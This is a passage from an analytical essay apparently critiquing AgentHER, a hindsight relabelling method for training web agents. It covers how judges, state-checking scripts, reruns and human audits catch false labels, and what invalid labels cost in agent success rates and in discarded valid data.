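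The judge's design may matter more than the model it uses. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a verifier that scores each run against a generated rubric. This verifier almost never marked a run as successful when a person would mark it as failed. Putting a newer model, GPT-5.2, into an older verifier improved it only modestly.

### Labels that the second judge never sees

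If none of the relabeller's three tries satisfies both judges, AgentHER can accept a label that only the relabeller approved, provided its confidence was at least 0.4 (80% of the usual threshold).

Under the pseudocode's version of this rule, a less confident label can get into the training data more easily than a more confident one. The system drops a label with a relabeller confidence of 0.9 if the second judge rejects it. A label with a confidence of 0.45 never reaches the second judge, but the system saves it as a fallback and can add it to the training data. The description in the text differs slightly because it would also allow a label that the second judge had rejected. Ding's cost estimate includes a second-judge call for every candidate, so the actual program may not follow the pseudocode.

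Retries also give false labels more chances to be accepted. If the second judge has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting each of three false labels, and the chances are independent, it will accept at least one 27% of the time. The risk is probably lower in practice because most attempts don't need a retry, with the relabeller averaging 1.27 calls per trajectory.

### Environment state and logs

A check against the website could have caught the GitLab error. A script could request the list of open issues, get 11, and compare that number with the agent's answer without having to interpret the agent's account.

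Someone has to write the script that checks whether an instruction was carried out. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, has 134 scripts that inspect the final state of applications, but they were written for tasks the benchmark's designers chose. A hindsight instruction is new, so it may have no script. One solution is to allow only instructions that an existing program can test, which makes labels more reliable but loses much of the variety that language models provide.

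Even a correct script can accept a false description if it checks too little. A script that checks only the final state will accept a claim that the agent turned on a setting that was already on. One that checks only a database will miss a false answer to the user. It may also miss damage elsewhere, such as a second booking that the agent cancelled by mistake. Expert annotators for *AgentRewardBench* recorded such side effects separately from success.

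Rule-based checks can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* found that they rejected many web attempts that experts considered successful, which made some agents look worse than they were.

Logs help detect false descriptions when they record an action's effect as well as the action itself. But a model can still misread such a log. The relabelling model used by Li and colleagues, for example, wrongly described a cooled tomato as being in the fridge. A program that checked for a message confirming the placement would have rejected this label.

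### Running the task again

Another test is to give the agent the new instruction and see whether it succeeds. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) used this test to build a library of written advice for software agents. A language model read failed attempts and wrote tasks that the recorded behaviour would have solved. The agent then attempted these tasks, and roughly half of the original failures became successes.

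A successful second run shows that the agent can do the task, but not that it did so the first time. Even if the agent lists all 11 issues correctly when given the new GitLab instruction, the original recording still ends with the wrong answer. The safe response is to train on the second recording and discard the first, provided that a reliable test confirms that the second run succeeded.

A failed rerun also doesn't prove that a label is false. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time might have done it in the first run, and would then fail the rerun 70% of the time. Repeating the test several times would help, but each run requires resetting the environment, which is quick for a copy of a website and much slower for a robot in a kitchen.

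### Human audit

People can notice errors that no program was written to find. Ding asked three doctoral students in language processing to rate whether 200 relabelled attempts from each benchmark correctly and completely demonstrated their new instructions. The students saw each full trajectory and its new instruction, but not the original instruction or the judges' scores.

The published WebArena percentages correspond to these counts:

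| Labels in the sample of 200 | Rated valid | Rated invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the relabeller's own check | 159 | 10 |
| Rejected by that check | 12 | 19 |
| Accepted by both judges | 133 | 4 |

With one judge, 10 of 169 labels were invalid, which gives a precision of 94.1%, and with two judges, 4 of 137 were invalid, which gives 97.1%. Because there were so few errors, the true share of invalid labels could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11% with one judge and from 1% to 7% with two.

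If the 137 labels are a subset of the 169, the second judge removed 6 of the 10 invalid labels that had got past the relabeller (60%) and 26 of the 159 valid ones (16%). It still accepted the other 4 invalid labels, and 10 cases are too few to show whether the two models' errors were independent.

The audit can also miss false descriptions. Each annotator spent about three hours per benchmark, or 54 seconds per attempt on average, which isn't long to read an entire web session and notice that 11 issues had become 8. An annotator who took "list" to mean displaying the page might also accept the GitLab label, so the precision figures depend partly on how people interpret the instructions.

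A sample can miss rare errors. If one accepted label in 100 contained a particular kind of false claim, a sample of 137 would have a 25% chance of including none. At that rate, about 21 of the 2,144 labels that AgentHER accepted from WebArena would contain the error, which could be enough to corrupt the training data for an uncommon instruction.

People also judge somewhat less independently if they see a model's explanation first. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* tested this by comparing annotators' judgements before and after they read the verifier's reasoning. Ding's annotators didn't see the scores, which removes one source of influence.

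Besides estimating precision, an audit can show which mistakes judges share. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers for this. In relabelling, the auditor would record what kinds of false claims got through, such as an invented cancellation or an incomplete list, as well as how many.

### Do fewer invalid labels produce better agents?

To test the effect on training, Ding fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on WebArena tasks kept out of its training data:

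| Training method | Invalid labels | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Without preference pairs | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| Without severity weights | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| Without the second judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| Without the confidence filter | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random prompts instead of hindsight labels | Not measured | 20.4% |
| Successful attempts only | – | 17.8% |

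The difference in success between the relabelled sets with the fewest and most invalid labels is consistent with false labels doing harm. Removing the confidence filter added about 12 percentage points of invalid labels and lowered success by 4.2 points. Between these extremes, however, success did not consistently fall as the share of invalid labels rose. The agent trained with 5.9% invalid labels did better than the one with 4.3%, and two agents whose labels were equally accurate differed by 2.5 points.

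The gain of 0.8 points from the second judge may be real, but it is weak evidence that catching a few more false labels improves an agent. Part of the reason is that changes like this affect more than the labels. Without severity weights, for instance, a badly flawed attempt counts as much as a good one even if both have true descriptions. The differences are also small. Results from three training runs typically varied by about 0.4 points, and a benchmark with a few hundred test tasks can't measure a success rate to within one point.

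Training with random prompts gave 20.4%, compared with 17.8% for successful attempts alone, even though the prompts had no reliable connection to what the agent had done. So about 2.6 points of the full system's 8.7-point gain didn't require correct labels. The model may have learned general skills from the recordings, such as how to move around a website. The preference pairs may also have helped, because the model learns from them that the trajectory is a poor match for the instruction the agent failed to carry out, whatever the new prompt is.

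When Ding instead trained a model on the failed attempts with their original instructions, success fell to 13.9%, below the result of training on successful attempts alone. All of these instructions were false descriptions, since the agent had failed to follow them. They may have done more harm than random prompts because each was paired with a plausible but unsuccessful way of doing the task, while random prompts produced errors with no consistent pattern. The two training methods may also have differed in other ways that explain the result.

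### What the harm bound leaves out

Ding also gives a formula for how many false labels the method can tolerate. Let *p* be label precision, Δ the gain from perfectly labelled data, and ε the greatest harm that an invalid label can do. The expected gain is at least

$$p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\varepsilon,$$

which is positive as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{p}{1-p}\,\Delta.$$

Relabelling still helps if ε is less than about 33 times Δ at a precision of 97.1%, or about 16 times Δ at 94.1%. The formula behind these seemingly generous margins assumes that the judges' errors are independent and that each error does limited harm. Ding calls it a plausibility argument, not a guarantee.

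The first assumption fails when errors are concentrated in one instruction. Suppose 40 of the roughly 62 invalid labels in the WebArena data are "cancel the order", assigned after the agent clicked a button that did nothing, while only 20 labels with this instruction come from real cancellations. Overall precision is still 97.1%, but precision for this instruction is 33%. The limit on ε falls from 33 times the benefit to half the benefit, and an agent that imitates the most common behaviour will click the button and stop.

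The formula also does not account for the amount of data. It averages over the accepted labels, so the predicted gain is the same for 10 labels as for 2,000 with the same precision. A filter that discarded nearly all the labels could therefore score very well.

### The cost of rejecting true labels

Strict checks discard useful data. Of the WebArena labels that the relabeller's own check rejected, the annotators rated 12 (38.7%) valid, which was 7% of the 171 valid labels in the sample. Adding the second judge raised the number of valid labels discarded to 38, or 22%.

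In the audit sample, the second judge removed 26 valid labels and 6 invalid ones. Assuming each label has a fixed effect, these removals would be worthwhile only if an invalid label did more than 4.3 times as much harm as a valid one did good.

The break-even ratio improves to 1.6 for the full set of 3,000 failures, where the relabeller can try again after a rejection. One judge accepted about 2,340 labels, and two judges together accepted 2,144. At the audited precisions, adding the second judge leaves about 120 fewer valid labels and 76 fewer invalid ones. The gap between 4.3 and 1.6 shows that a sample with 10 errors is too small to estimate the ratio precisely.

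Losing data probably had little effect in this experiment. When Ding increased the number of failures from 2,000 to 3,000, the success rate rose from 24.7% to 26.5%, and another 2,000 failures added only 0.7 points. At the first of those rates, losing 8% of the labels would lower success by a few tenths of a point. The second judge was also cheap, raising the cost of processing all 3,000 failures from about $1.80 to $3.

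The same strictness could remove most of the examples of a rare task. If an agent has cancelled an order only five times and the judges reject two of those attempts, it has little left to learn from. Lowering the threshold for rare tasks is risky because their labels also tend to be the least reliable. A person could instead review the rejected labels for those tasks and restore the true ones.

Some methods, such as *E-valuator* (2025), limit the probability that a verifier will flag a successful trajectory as unsuccessful. This protects good data, but it doesn't limit how many failures the verifier accepts. A relabeller needs to limit that second error too, which requires collecting known failures, including the near misses that models are most likely to mistake for successes.
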